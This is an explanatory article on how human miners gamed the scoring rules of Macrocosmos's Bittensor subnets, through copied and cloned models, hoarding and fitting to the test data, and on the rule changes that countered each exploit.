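# How miners gamed Macrocosmos's Bittensor subnets, and how the rules changed

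## How Macrocosmos's subnets pay miners, and what counts as gaming

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays anonymous participants in cryptocurrency for AI work, such as training a language model or collecting data. The network halved its output of new tokens in December 2025, which Weiss (2025) covered in the *Fortune* article *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer, just halved*.

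The design borrows from Bitcoin, where strangers lend computing power to a shared ledger and receive new coins in return. Bitcoin miners solve puzzles whose answers any computer can check instantly, but there is no such check for the quality of a language model. On Bittensor, somebody has to decide how to measure the work, and miners can usually read the measuring code before they start.

### Who does what, and who gets paid

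Bittensor consists of subnets, which are separate markets that each have their own task and their own rule for scoring and paying participants. There were 128 subnets in January 2026 (Quinque, Brady and Cruz, 2026, *Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks*). A subnet's owner sets the task and writes the scoring rule. Miners do the work, and validators score it and report the scores to the blockchain. Bittensor calls these reported scores "weights", a term also used for the numbers inside a trained model. To avoid confusion, we call the scores "reward weights" and the numbers "model weights". Validators also hold stake, meaning tokens that they or their backers commit to the network, and a validator with more stake has more influence.

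Subnets pay miners from emissions, which are newly created tokens. Bittensor's *Emissions*, a page of the network's documentation, describes the rules as of November 2026. The chain creates half a TAO (the network's main token) every twelve seconds, about 3,600 a day, and divides it among trading pools for the subnets' own tokens. Subnets whose tokens have higher prices get larger shares. Participants receive their pay in the subnet's token, by default about every 72 minutes, with 41% going to miners, 41% to validators and their backers, and 18% to the subnet's owner. Owners can now change that split, but the miners' share cannot fall below 33%. Some owners also burn part of the miners' pay, which means withholding or destroying it. Under the formula in Learn Bittensor's *Emission*, the more miner pay a subnet withholds, the less new TAO it receives.

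Several validators score the same miners, and the chain merges their scores through a procedure called Yuma Consensus. For each miner, the procedure finds the highest score supported by validators with at least half the stake, and lowers any score above it to that level. In Bittensor's example, three validators with 40, 35 and 25 units of stake give one miner scores of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. Validators with only 40% of the stake gave the miner more than 0.20, so the 0.60 counts as 0.20. The miner gets 26% of the miners' pay, instead of the 33.5% it would have received without the cut. Learn Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains that validators earn more by staying close to the consensus, so the generous validator loses income too.

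All this protects a subnet against a validator who favours a friend, but not against a miner who fools every validator at once. Validators on a subnet generally run the same scoring code, which the owner publishes. If that code has a flaw, honest validators will agree on the wrong scores and the chain will pay out in full based on them.

There is little independent evidence on whether pay follows quality. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined 6.7 million daily wallet records from the 64 subnets active up to February 2025. Among miners, pay correlated weakly with a performance score (0.10 to 0.30) and much more strongly with the miner's own stake (0.50 to 0.80). I would not rely heavily on either result.

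Their performance score measures how far validators agree about a miner, not the miner's quality. A miner who earns well and leaves the earnings in place also builds up a large stake, so the stake may be a result of the pay. Both authors work at FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, and their data stop the day before an upgrade that changed how subnets obtain their share.

### Macrocosmos and its three subnets

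Macrocosmos is a company that owns and runs several subnets and writes their scoring rules. There are public records of risks and rule changes for three of the subnets.

Subnet 9 trains language models. From November 2023 it ran as a contest in which each miner submitted a complete model. In June 2025 Macrocosmos relaunched it as IOTA (Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture), which splits one large model into layers and spreads them over many miners' machines. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA* gives two reasons for the change. Every miner had needed hardware that could hold a whole model, and paying only the winner had "encouraged model hoarding", in which a miner kept a better model unpublished while the current one was still earning. IOTA runs several checks that miners are really training, then pays them in proportion to their share of the verified work. In February 2026 Macrocosmos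 opened IOTA to anyone with a Mac, according to The TAO Daily.

Subnet 13, or Data Universe, pays miners for social-media posts they scrape from Reddit and X. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 13 Data Universe* puts the stock at more than 55 billion posts and comments. Fresh, unduplicated posts on topics that validators have requested earn the most, and posts more than 30 days old earn nothing. Validators cannot scrape everything again, so they check samples and use the proportion that passes to calculate each miner's credibility. The formula in Macrocosmos' *Data Universe Incentive Mechanism* multiplies a miner's score by its credibility raised to the power 2.5, so a miner keeps about 77% of its score at a credibility of 0.9 and about 18% at 0.5.

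Subnet 1, Apex, is now a platform for competitions in code and trained models. In November 2026 Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Apex* listed three: getting a simulated humanoid robot over boxes, getting a simulated gripper to fit pegs into a board, and cutting delays in the routing software of an outside sponsor, URnetwork. The miner with the best entry receives all the miners' pay for that competition until someone submits a clearly better one. Macrocosmos hides the winning code for a set period so that rivals cannot resubmit it, and burns a growing share of the leader's pay until someone overtakes them.

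### How subnet 9 scored a model in 2024

The original contest on subnet 9 has the most detailed design document. *LLM pretraining*, a white paper (Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues, August 2024), describes each step from upload to payment.

A miner trained a model within a size limit, then about 7 billion parameters in the main competition, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. To establish ownership, the miner also recorded the model's location and hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, on the blockchain. A model had to be public to earn anything, and any other miner could then download it and train it further, as Macrocosmos intended.

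Validators then downloaded the models and drew a random sample of text from FineWeb Edu, a very large public collection of web pages. They drew a new sample for each evaluation because miners could read the validators' code and would have memorised a fixed test. Before scoring the models, the validators ran a crude check by having each one generate some text. They gave any model whose output was too repetitive an infinite loss, which eliminated it.

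For the rest, the validators computed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Over $T$ predicted words or word fragments it is

$$L = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x_t)\right),$$

where $P(y_t \mid x_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

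The perplexities did not set the pay directly. Validators cut the sample into batches and compared every model with every other on each batch. The lower perplexity won, except that a newer model had to beat an older one by a set margin, the improvement threshold. With $n$ models and $m$ batches, a model that won $W_i$ comparisons had a win rate of

$$R_i = \frac{W_i}{(n-1)\,m}.$$

With 11 models and 100 batches, for example, each model went through 1,000 comparisons, and 900 wins made a win rate of 0.9. Only the number of wins mattered, so a model that barely won every comparison scored the same as one that won them all by a wide margin.

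Last came the conversion into reward weights, through a softmax, a formula that turns a list of scores into shares adding up to one:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{R_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the "temperature", not a number of words, and it controls how steeply the shares favour the leader. Macrocosmos set it at 0.01, so a lead of five percentage points in win rate becomes a 148-fold difference in pay. Macrocosmos and colleagues put the best model's share at 96%, but the share depends on the models' win rates. A leader with one serious rival three points behind would get about 95%, and two models with equal win rates would get equal pay. Validators smoothed the results with a moving average before reporting them.

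The steep rewards were deliberate. Macrocosmos and colleagues argued that demand for AI concentrates on the leading models, so a second-best model is worth little, and that a contest with one prize draws committed professionals rather than hobbyists with a laptop. Steep rewards also mean that a miner who fakes a lead can earn almost the whole prize. The group estimated that the subnet's miners had earned about $5 million in total, which is more than half a million dollars a month over the nine months since launch. That total covers all earnings and doesn't show how much came from gaming.

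### Three ways to earn without delivering

A miner games a subnet by raising its score without supplying what the score is meant to reward. The score is meant to reward a good language model on subnet 9, real and recent posts on subnet 13, and a solution that works outside the test on Apex. This definition covers quite different kinds of conduct, and the miner is not always to blame.

Gaming sometimes means breaking a stated rule. The URnetwork competition on Apex has the most explicit rules against it. URnetwork inspects every winning patch by hand to decide whether it is a genuine improvement or "an exploit of the measuring instrument". A miner who fabricates measurements, disables checks or tries to infer the hidden random seed loses the win, even if Apex has already promoted the entry to first place. Macrocosmos describes this penalty but does not report that anyone has received it.

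Other miners may exploit a flaw in the scoring without breaking any rule. On subnet 9, miners were encouraged to download the leading model. Macrocosmos and colleagues pointed out that, without a minimum margin, a miner could have made a trivial change to that model and collected the reward. Owners usually fix such a flaw by changing the code, but they can also forbid the exploit, which makes using it a breach. URnetwork uses broad wording to try to forbid exploits that nobody has thought of yet. This can work only because a person reads the winning patch, whereas subnet 9 scored its models automatically.

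Some miners optimise exactly what the owner asked for when the owner asked for the wrong thing. Subnet 9 paid for low perplexity on FineWeb Edu, so miners had no reason to care about any other kind of text. Macrocosmos and colleagues called this "optimal behavior for the miners" and conceded that it might limit the models. Whether this counts as gaming is arguable, because the owner doesn't get what it wanted, but the miner deceives nobody and may not even know that the owner wanted something broader.

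This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and the white paper quotes it: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Macrocosmos and colleagues were concerned about standard benchmarks, the public tests on which developers compare their models. They reasoned that miners paid for benchmark results would fit their models to the benchmarks, so they paid for perplexity on a huge dataset, FineWeb Edu, instead. The dataset's size makes the answers hard to memorise, but perplexity is also a measure, and it became a target as soon as Macrocosmos paid miners for it.

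Macrocosmos has not settled on one remedy since. Quinque and colleagues treat the difficulty of defining a reliable score as the main constraint on such networks. In a March 2025 post on subnet 1, Macrocosmos warned that the more complex a scoring method is, the more likely someone is to exploit it. Its documentation for IOTA takes nearly the opposite view, that combining several independent checks in a score makes it not worthwhile to learn any single trick. Both can be right, because each new check closes one loophole but adds code that may contain another.

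### Risks, fixes and incidents

Nearly all the evidence about gaming on these subnets comes from Macrocosmos itself. The company describes risks in its design papers and documentation, and lists fixes in the release notes that accompany new versions of its code on GitHub. As far as is known, none of these sources identifies a miner or gives the amount of money taken or the number of incidents. A company that wants people to trust its subnets has little reason to volunteer such details, and publishing a working exploit would also teach it to others.

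This section treats gaming as a reported incident only where Macrocosmos states that miners were actually doing it, and even then the report is the company's own. Descriptions of possible attacks are weaker evidence. For instance, Macrocosmos and colleagues describe two "known examples" of ways to damage a model so that rivals cannot train it further, but they do not make clear whether miners had done this on subnet 9 or whether the company only knew that it was possible. A fix is somewhat better evidence that miners had exploited a weakness, because programmers have limited time and tend to fix what is causing trouble, but they also close holes that nobody has used.

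## Copied models and the rule that a new model must be clearly better

Because every model that earned rewards on subnet 9 was public, the cheapest way to get a winning one was to download it. In *Validator*, its guide to running the scoring code, Macrocosmos even told miners that they "can and should copy other miners". Macrocosmos and colleagues argued that if anyone can continue training the best model, no miner can build an unbeatable private lead, and newcomers do not have to pay for training from scratch. They called the practice "rebasing", after a programmers' term for moving your changes onto a newer version of the code.

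But a miner could also download the best model, skip the training and upload it again.

### Why an unimproved copy could win

A miner could copy the leading model, make small random changes to a few of its weights and upload the result. The two models would predict text almost equally well, with the copy having slightly lower perplexity on some batches of test text and the original on others. If the model with the lower perplexity wins each batch, the copy would win about half the batches against the original and do as well as the original against every other model. Over many evaluations the two would earn about the same, so the copier would get half the prize for a few minutes' work, and nine such copies would reduce the original's share to a tenth.

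The improvement threshold, or epsilon, prevents this by giving the older model a head start. Validators multiply the older model's loss by $(1-\epsilon)$ before they compare, so a newer model wins a batch only if

$$L_{\text{new}} < (1-\epsilon)\,L_{\text{old}}.$$

In August 2024 epsilon was 0.5%, and the subnet's best 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of about 8.60 on FineWeb Edu, so a new model had to get below 8.557 to beat it. Small random changes hardly ever improve a model that much, so a tweaked copy loses to the original on almost every batch.

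The rule's strictness depends on whether validators take the 0.5% off perplexity or off cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Macrocosmos and colleagues define the loss as perplexity, and Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9*, an older documentation page, also measures quality by perplexity. The sample code in *Validator* uses only the word "loss", which in most training code means cross-entropy. A perplexity of 8.60 corresponds to a cross-entropy of 2.152. Taking 0.5% off that gives 2.141, or a perplexity of about 8.51, so if the rule applies to cross-entropy, a newcomer would have to cut perplexity by 1.1% instead of 0.5%. Perplexity is the better-supported reading, but only the code that computes the loss could confirm it.

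The threshold also applies when miners update their own models. A new upload gets a new date, so a miner who uploads a slightly better model loses the head start over rival models uploaded since the old one. Macrocosmos therefore advised miners to update only when their loss had fallen by the full threshold.

### How clones could still take the lead

The head start protected an original model against its copies, but it also made the original win every batch against every copy. Because pay depended on a model's win rate over all rivals, a miner could raise the model's score by uploading copies that were certain to lose to it.

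In this example with invented numbers, model Y is the oldest on the subnet and beats a newer model, X, on 60% of batches once the threshold is applied. X's owner then uploads a clone of X as a separate entry. X beats the clone on every batch because it is older, and Y beats each of them on 60%.

| Win rate | Y | X | Clone of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clone | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| After the clone | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

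X's new win rate is 0.70, the average of 0.40 against Y and 1.00 against the clone. At the subnet's softmax temperature of 0.01, a model with a lead of ten percentage points earns about 22,000 times as much, so X now gets almost all the pay, even though no model has improved and Y still beats X in a direct comparison.

The number of clones needed depends on how much better Y is. If Y beats X on a share $p$ of batches, and both do equally well against everyone else, X's owner needs more than

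$$\frac{2p-1}{1-p}$$

clones. One is enough when $p$ is 0.6, and nine when it is 0.9. If Y wins every batch, no number of clones will help. Each clone takes up a miner's place on the subnet, but the sample code in *Validator* allows for 256 places, so nine is not out of the question.

This is a known weakness of the Borda count, a voting method in which a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked lower on each ballot. A party can gain by nominating several near-identical candidates. On subnet 9, each batch acted as a ballot, with the models as candidates.

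Macrocosmos and colleagues had argued in August 2024 that nobody gained from running several miners, because only one model could win at a time. They were right that the extra entries would earn almost nothing themselves, but they overlooked that a losing entry could raise the winner's score.

### Two fixes in October 2024

Macrocosmos' *Releases*, the release notes for subnet 9's code, lists two fixes within eleven days. The first, in version 4.5.0 on 4 October, is a "model copy exploit fix". Macrocosmos explained it in one line: "Binary pairwise win rates are not applied (average loss ranking per validation page)". A page is a chunk of the test text.

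Taken literally, the wording means that Macrocosmos had dropped win rates and now ranked the models by their average loss on each page. But "not" may be a typo for "now", in which case validators still compared models in pairs, and the average loss on a page decided which model won. The second fix still refers to win rates, which suggests a typo, unless Macrocosmos had brought them back in the meantime.

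It isn't clear that either version of the change would have stopped clones. Averaging reduces the role of luck, which hurts a copier who hopes to win half the batches by chance. But a clone that ranks just below X on every page still adds one to the number of rivals X beats, whether validators count wins or places in a ranking.

The second fix, in version 4.5.3 on 15 October, dealt with clones. By then the threshold shrank as the older model aged, down to a fixed minimum. Before computing win rates, validators now discarded every model that could not beat all earlier models even at that minimum. As a result, Macrocosmos wrote, "clones can no longer provide an artificially high win rate". In the constructed example, the clone cannot beat X by any margin, so validators discard it. They also discard X, which is worse than Y, so Y gets all the pay.

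The words "can no longer" suggest that clones had been distorting the scores until then. This is nearly a report of actual gaming, but Macrocosmos did not say who did it, how often or for how much money.

A weaker form of the trick may have survived, judging by the wording of the note. Suppose X is better than Y by more than the minimum margin but less than the current one. X's owner trains the clone further until it beats both X and Y by just over the minimum. The clone then passes the filter, loses to X at the larger current margin, and raises X's win rate as before. This could no longer put a worse model on top, but it could bring a slightly better one there some days early.

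### Hoarding, and a threshold that shrinks

A high threshold protects well against copies, but it also protects a leader who has stopped publishing. Macrocosmos and colleagues described the most profitable strategy on subnet 9 as keeping one model at the top of the leaderboard and several better ones in reserve. The leader already receives nearly all the pay, so publishing a better model earns nothing more and lets rivals download it. They saw some merit in the strategy, because two miners who both held reserves would answer each other's releases and the best loss would fall steeply. But a miner without a serious rival has no reason to release anything. They called this a "design flaw" that sharing models "fails to correct by itself".

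A fixed threshold makes it safer for the leading miner to hold back improvements. With epsilon at 0.5%, a rival whose model is 0.3% better than the leader's wins hardly anything, no matter how long the leader goes without submitting a better one.

Macrocosmos's remedy was to let the margin shrink as the older model aged. *Taoverse Package*, the description of the code library behind the subnet, lists both a fixed threshold and one with linear decay, and the owner can choose between them for each competition. With linear decay, the margin at time $t$ after the older model's upload is

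$$\epsilon(t) = \epsilon_0 - (\epsilon_0 - \epsilon_{\min})\,\min\!\left(\frac{t}{\tau},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the starting margin, $\epsilon_{\min}$ the floor and $\tau$ the time it takes to get there. Under the settings of November 2024 the margin fell from 0.5% to 0.05% in seven days. To beat a perplexity of 8.60, a newcomer needed less than 8.557 on the first day, 8.576 halfway through the week and 8.596 at the end of it. A rival who was 0.1% better on every batch would take over after a little more than six days.

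The leader therefore has a reason to release a reserve model before any rival publishes. If the leader waits, the reserve model will be newer than the rival's model and will have to beat it by the full starting margin.

Macrocosmos first tried a lower fixed margin. Macrocosmos' *Releases* for August and September 2024 describe a second competition for 7-billion-parameter models, identical to the first except for an epsilon of 0.1%. Every model in the first competition automatically entered the second. The experiment ran for about three weeks and ended at the block where the decaying threshold began. Validators also started to retest models that had lost, because a model that loses now may win when the margin is smaller.

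Macrocosmos then kept changing the settings. The dates are those of the release notes, and most changes took effect a few days later.

| Date | Margin a new model must clear | Time to reach the floor |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Fixed at 0.5% (0.1% in the experiment) | – |
| 2 September 2024 | 0.5%, falling to 0.1% | Two weeks for 14-billion models |
| 4 October 2024 | 0.5%, falling to 0.01% | Within days, one week and then ten days for 14-billion models |
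| 8 November 2024 | 0.5%, falling to 0.05% | 7 days |
| 3 December 2024 | 0.5%, falling to 0.02% | 4 days (3-billion models) or 5 days (14-billion) |
| 16 January 2025 | 0.5%, apparently falling to 0.05% | 7 days (3-billion) or 10 days (14-billion) |

The September floor is inferred from the October note, which gives the new floor as 0.0001 "instead of 0.001". The January entry is uncertain because Macrocosmos labelled two sets of values "Updated". The first set matches December's settings, so the second is presumably the new one. Macrocosmos' *Releases* for March 2025 also record a ten-day decay for a new text-to-speech competition.

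Macrocosmos gave no reasons for these changes in the notes, but the drawbacks of a low or high floor are fairly clear. With a floor of 0.01%, almost any real improvement eventually wins, so leaders have to keep improving their models. But 0.01% of 8.60 is less than a thousandth of a point. A miner might gain that much by downloading the leader's model and training it briefly, and would then take nearly the whole prize from the miner who paid for the expensive part of the training. A low floor also weakens the clone filter, which uses the same number as its threshold for a new model. A floor of 0.05% requires five times the gain and protects the original better, but smaller improvements earn nothing, so miners have little reason to publish them.

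The decay period involves the same trade-off. Four days gives a leader little time to hoard, but also little time to earn back the cost of training. Macrocosmos tried its fastest decay in December and apparently went back to a slower one six weeks later, which may mean the December decay was too fast.

There is no good evidence on whether the decay reduced hoarding. When Macrocosmos introduced IOTA, it complained about hoarding in the contest as it stood in August 2024, before the margin began to shrink.

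### Separate rules on Apex

Apex also has problems with copying and hoarding, because Macrocosmos pays only the leader of each competition and eventually publishes the winning entry. Macrocosmos uses several rules to discourage them on Apex, whereas subnet 9 relied on a single number for both.

Two of them work mainly against copying. The first is the delay before the winning code becomes public, which varies by competition, according to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Incentive Mechanism*. In November 2026 Macrocosmos revealed entries one day after evaluation in the peg-fitting competition and two days after in the humanoid one. During the delay, the leader can earn while nobody else can download the entry. The delay may also reduce hoarding a little, since a miner can submit a better entry without immediately showing rivals how it works. But rivals have to wait a day or two before they can build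 on it.

Once the code is public, the required margin is meant to stop copies from winning. In the two robot competitions, a challenger must beat the leader's score by more than 1%. All entries in a round face the same simulated conditions, and Macrocosmos scores the leader again under them, so an unaltered copy should score about the same as the original and miss the margin.

Without the new score, a 1% margin would be too small, because whether a model beat the leader's old score would be roughly a matter of chance. For an earlier competition, the Humanoid Olympics, Macrocosmos ran the same robot controller under the conditions of 20 different rounds, and its score typically varied by about 1.1%.

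When measurements are noisy, the required margin can be large. The first round of the URnetwork competition requires a 26.9% improvement, based on nine runs of each entry and a statistical test, because URnetwork found that luck could produce smaller gains. Copiers also gain nothing by resubmitting a winning patch that URnetwork has adopted, because the patch is then part of the code that the next round's entries have to improve on.

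The 1% margin does not shrink with time, so a miner who improves on the leader by 0.8% earns nothing. On its own, the margin would encourage hoarding, as the fixed threshold did on subnet 9.

Miners also pay a fee for each submission, $10 or $20 in the current competitions and as little as $1 in some that have ended. They can make four submissions a day from each account key. Macrocosmos does not explain the fee, but its main effect is probably to discourage copying, because it is expensive to submit dozens of random variations of the leader's code in the hope that one clears the margin by luck. A miner with several keys can get around the daily limit but still has to pay for every attempt. The fee does not reduce hoarding and may make it slightly worse, since a miner must now pay to publish an improvement that might not win.

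To discourage hoarding, Macrocosmos burns part of an unchallenged leader's pay. *Subnet 1 Current Competitions*, an older copy of the rules, gives the figures for Apex's first competition, on data compression. Macrocosmos burned 90% of the pay from the start, and the other 10% went to the leader. The leader's share fell linearly over ten days and returned to 10% when a new entry beat the top score.

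A burn costs the leader money even when there is no rival, and it doesn't reduce the margin by which a new model must beat the leader, which guards against copies. The decaying threshold on subnet 9 shrank that margin over time and cost the leader nothing when there was no rival. But a burn penalizes a miner who has no better model to publish as much as one who is withholding a better model.

Miners could also exploit the reset, at least under the older rules, which did not exclude the leader's own entries from triggering it. A miner with a 5% improvement could release it in steps of just over 1%, restarting the payments each time they ran low. A fee of $10 or $20 per entry would do little to discourage this.

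## Models fitted to the evaluation data

The rules against copying decide which miner gets paid for a model, on the assumption that lower perplexity means a better model. A miner can make that assumption false by fitting a model to the evaluation data.

A miner can memorise the test by training on the texts that validators will use until the model predicts them almost perfectly. If validators draw new texts each time, a miner may still be able to work out the next draw and train on that batch just before they use it. A miner can also specialise by training only on the kind of text that validators score. A specialised model does predict new text of that kind better, but it may be no better, or even worse, at anything else.

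### Why the test had to be random

Because miners could read the validators' code, Macrocosmos and colleagues expected a fixed test to lead to "trivial memorization strategies, rendering the subnet useless". In March 2024, before the FineWeb Edu test, the subnet was already scoring models on random pages of RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset, according to *Subnet 9 (iota)* (2024), a documentation page from the Bittensor data site Taostats.

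A rough calculation shows why sampling from a huge dataset works against memorisation. Suppose a model knows a share $f$ of the dataset by heart and has an ordinary perplexity of $L$ on the rest. On a large random sample, its perplexity will be about

$$L^{\,1-f}.$$

If $L$ is 8.60, the miner has to memorise about 0.23% of the dataset to gain the 0.5% that a new model needed in August 2024. That 0.23% is billions of words, because FineWeb Edu contains trillions. A miner could memorise all of a fixed test of a few pages and get a perplexity close to 1.

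### What the white paper's own figures show

Sampling does nothing to hide which dataset the test comes from. Macrocosmos and colleagues expected most miners to train on the dataset that validators scored, and admitted that any expert would see this as a "major red-flag for overfitting". Their answer was that the models also did well on common benchmarks the miners were not training on. They published these perplexities, where lower is better:

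| Model | Wikitext | RefinedWeb | FineWeb Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet 9's 7-billion winner | 7.084 | 13.648 | 8.593 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.563 | 11.063 | 9.938 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.93 | 9.113 | 7.178 |
| Subnet 9's 700-million winner | 15.89 | 15.57 | 15.21 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 19.50 | 23.89 | 19.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.8 billion) | 9.79 | 15.19 | 12.09 |

The winning 7-billion-parameter model beat Falcon-7B only on FineWeb Edu, the dataset on which Macrocosmos was paying miners to perform well. Its perplexity there was 14% lower than Falcon's, but 8% higher on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 23% higher on RefinedWeb. Macrocosmos and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the subnet had matched models like Falcon "across every benchmark test that was used".

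The RefinedWeb result is a little unfair to the subnet's model, because Falcon's developers trained Falcon mainly on RefinedWeb. That gave it the same kind of advantage there as the subnet's model had on FineWeb Edu. But the pattern is similar against Mistral-7B. The subnet's model was 20% worse than Mistral on FineWeb Edu, 44% worse on Wikitext and 50% worse on RefinedWeb.

The 700-million-parameter winner compared best with other models on RefinedWeb, which was the scored dataset at the time. It beat GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, by 19% on Wikitext, 22% on FineWeb Edu and 35% on RefinedWeb. On RefinedWeb it also came within 3% of Phi-2, a Microsoft model almost four times its size, but it was 26% worse than Phi-2 on FineWeb Edu and 62% worse on Wikitext. Macrocosmos and colleagues called the RefinedWeb comparison with Phi-2 "a remarkable result" and did not mention the other two.

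These gaps are approximate. Perplexity is an average over word fragments, and developers split text into fragments differently, so two models' figures are not strictly comparable. But each model splits text the same way for every dataset, so differences in splitting can't easily explain why the gaps change so much between datasets. In all four comparisons, the subnet's model did best on the dataset its miner was competing on.

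This is evidence of specialisation, not memorisation. To get from Falcon's perplexity of 9.938 to 8.593 by memorisation alone, a model would have to memorise about 6% of FineWeb Edu, which is more than 7 billion parameters can store. The white paper does not compare a model's perplexity on pages its miner trained on with its perplexity on unused pages from the same dataset, which would be the direct test. Macrocosmos and colleagues were probably right that the dataset was too large to memorise, but they were wrong to treat that as proof that the models were not fitted to it.

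The change of dataset in mid-2024 also made the subnet's progress look faster than it was. Macrocosmos switched from RefinedWeb to FineWeb Edu because it thought poor data was holding the miners back. The best perplexity in the 7-billion-parameter competition then fell suddenly, which Macrocosmos and colleagues attributed to "an improved dataset". But FineWeb Edu is also easier to predict. Falcon's perplexity is 10% lower on it than on RefinedWeb, and Mistral's is 21% lower, although nobody on the subnet had worked on either model.

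Macrocosmos initially made a mistake in the code for the switch. According to its release notes of 25 June, the previous version would have kept testing older models on RefinedWeb. Older models would have been tested on harder text than newer ones, so a newer model could have won without being better.

### Training on the next batch

Random sampling fails if a miner can predict the sample, because each test uses little text. In October 2024 Macrocosmos cut the sample from 18 pages to 11, apparently because the new 14-billion-parameter models took so long to evaluate. Any of these models could memorise 11 pages, though not the whole of FineWeb Edu.

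Until November 2024, each validator tested models on its own samples. Honest validators could therefore disagree by chance about two similar models, and on Bittensor a validator who departs from the consensus earns less. In its *September 12, 2024 Report* (2024), Macrocosmos planned to reduce the variance between validators by making the test larger. Release 4.6.0, on 8 November, instead had all validators use the same batches. This removes the disagreement caused by different samples, but a model that happens to suit the shared data now does well with every validator.

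Shared batches also make it more profitable to predict the test. Validators need a common way to choose the pages, presumably a rule based on information they can all see, and a miner who runs a validator can apply the same rule. Predicting a shared sample inflates the miner's score from every validator. When validators draw separately, predicting one validator's sample inflates only the score from that validator, and the chain lowers that score unless validators with half the stake support it.

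Macrocosmos therefore made validators wait before picking up a new model, "to prevent exploits by training on the exact upcoming batch". The miner has to commit to a model before the batch is known, and the hash on the blockchain would reveal any later change. The wait has to be at least as long as the time between when miners can predict the batch and when validators use it. If miners can work out a batch an hour ahead, a wait of 50 minutes still leaves them ten minutes to train on it.

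In the release notes, Macrocosmos did not give the length of the delay or say whether or how often miners had used the exploit. Macrocosmos introduced the delay in the same release as the shared batches, so the delay may have prevented an exploit that the release would otherwise have made possible.

The release also dealt with overlapping test pages. Validators had chosen a random starting point for each page, so two pages could start close together and share some text. The shared text was then counted twice, which left less distinct text in an already small test, though miners had no obvious way to profit from this. Macrocosmos called the problem very rare in large datasets and at first fixed it only for FineWeb Edu.

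### From one dataset to six

A delay does not prevent specialisation, because training on FineWeb Edu prepares a model for any page of it. The remedy is to score models on other kinds of text too. In the *September 12, 2024 Report*, Macrocosmos promised several datasets by 17 September to encourage miners to diversify their training data, but the first mix came almost two months later.

| Release date | Text in the test | Where it applied | Pay that depended on code |
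|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2024 | FineWeb Edu | All competitions | None |
| 8 November 2024 | 95% FineWeb Edu, 5% code | One new 14-billion competition with 14% of the pay | 0.7% |
| 3 December 2024 | 85% FineWeb Edu, 15% code | The same competition, now with 40% of the pay | 6% |
| 16 January 2025 | 30% FineWeb, 25% FineWeb Edu, 35% code, 5% scientific papers, 5% mathematics | Both remaining competitions | 35% |

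The last column multiplies code's share of the test by the competition's share of the pay. This is only a rough guide to how much miners had to care about code, but it shows that the first step was small.

The November mix let Macrocosmos try out a second kind of text without disturbing the main competitions, but it gave miners little reason to change their training. If gains count in proportion to each dataset's weight, a model that was 10% better on code and equal on everything else improved its total score by 0.5%, just enough to reach the starting margin for a new model. Until Macrocosmos fixed a bug on 13 November, validators also failed to keep models that were winning on the mix but uncompetitive on FineWeb Edu alone, which were the models the experiment was supposed to find.

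In December the same improvement on code became worth 1.5%, in a competition that received almost three times as large a share of the pay. But 60% of the pay still went to competitions that tested models only on FineWeb Edu. In January Macrocosmos extended the wider test to all competitions and added scientific papers and mathematics. The mathematics came from two datasets with weights of 3% and 2%, so a miner could neglect it with little effect on its score. The test still didn't include conversation or languages other than English.

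The mix also did not change how validators scored models. In August 2024 Macrocosmos and colleagues had proposed testing models on coding and mathematics problems, but under the January rules validators still checked only how well a model predicted existing code and mathematical text. A model could therefore score well without being able to write a working program or solve an equation. Miners could also still specialise by matching their training data to the published percentages. That is harmless if the percentages match what users need, but Macrocosmos gave no reasons for them in the notes.

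According to *Bittensor Decentralized Training* (2024), a December slide deck by outside observers at Crucible Labs, more datasets should improve benchmark results but would also make the subnet more complex. In March 2025 the FineWeb Edu part of the test broke for several days and seemed to block the evaluation of other competitions. Macrocosmos switched it off on 21 March and restored it the next day with a new rule: validators skip any dataset that fails to load and rescale the weights of the others. If FineWeb Edu fails to load under that rule, code rises from 35% of the test to 47%, and a different model may win.

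### New test conditions on Apex

Macrocosmos runs Apex's evaluations centrally, so it can keep the random seed secret instead of relying on a delay. Miners cannot calculate the next test, but they have to trust Macrocosmos not to leak it.

In Text Clustering, a competition no longer listed as current by November 2026, miners wrote programs to sort about 5,000 short texts at a time into topics. Each round had three sets of posts from X and Reddit and one set of paper titles from arXiv, a public research archive. Macrocosmos excluded texts from recent rounds, so memorising them did not help. The programs had no internet access and could be at most 50,000 characters long, which is too short to hold even one round's titles. Macrocosmos included the titles to reward programs that work on more than social media, but the titles made up only a quarter of the score. Miners also knew in advance that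 titles would be included, so they could specialise in these two kinds of text.

In Humanoid Olympics, a single controller had to take a simulated robot through six athletic events, with four attempts at each. Every round, Macrocosmos changed the track's friction and the wind using a seed it never published, and the controller could not observe these conditions directly. Miners learned the conditions after each round but could not use them to predict the next round's. Macrocosmos also rescored the leader each round, so a high score earned in easy conditions was not enough to keep it in first place.

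But the events never changed. The ten hurdles always stood 8.5 metres apart, and a controller could win by learning that spacing even if it would fall on any other track. The current humanoid competition gives controllers less to memorise, because Macrocosmos redraws 196 of the 199 boxes in the robot's way. In the peg-fitting competition, Macrocosmos warns miners that it holds out some families and ranges of conditions entirely. If those appear only in live rounds, the competition also tests whether a controller copes with conditions its miner could not practise on.

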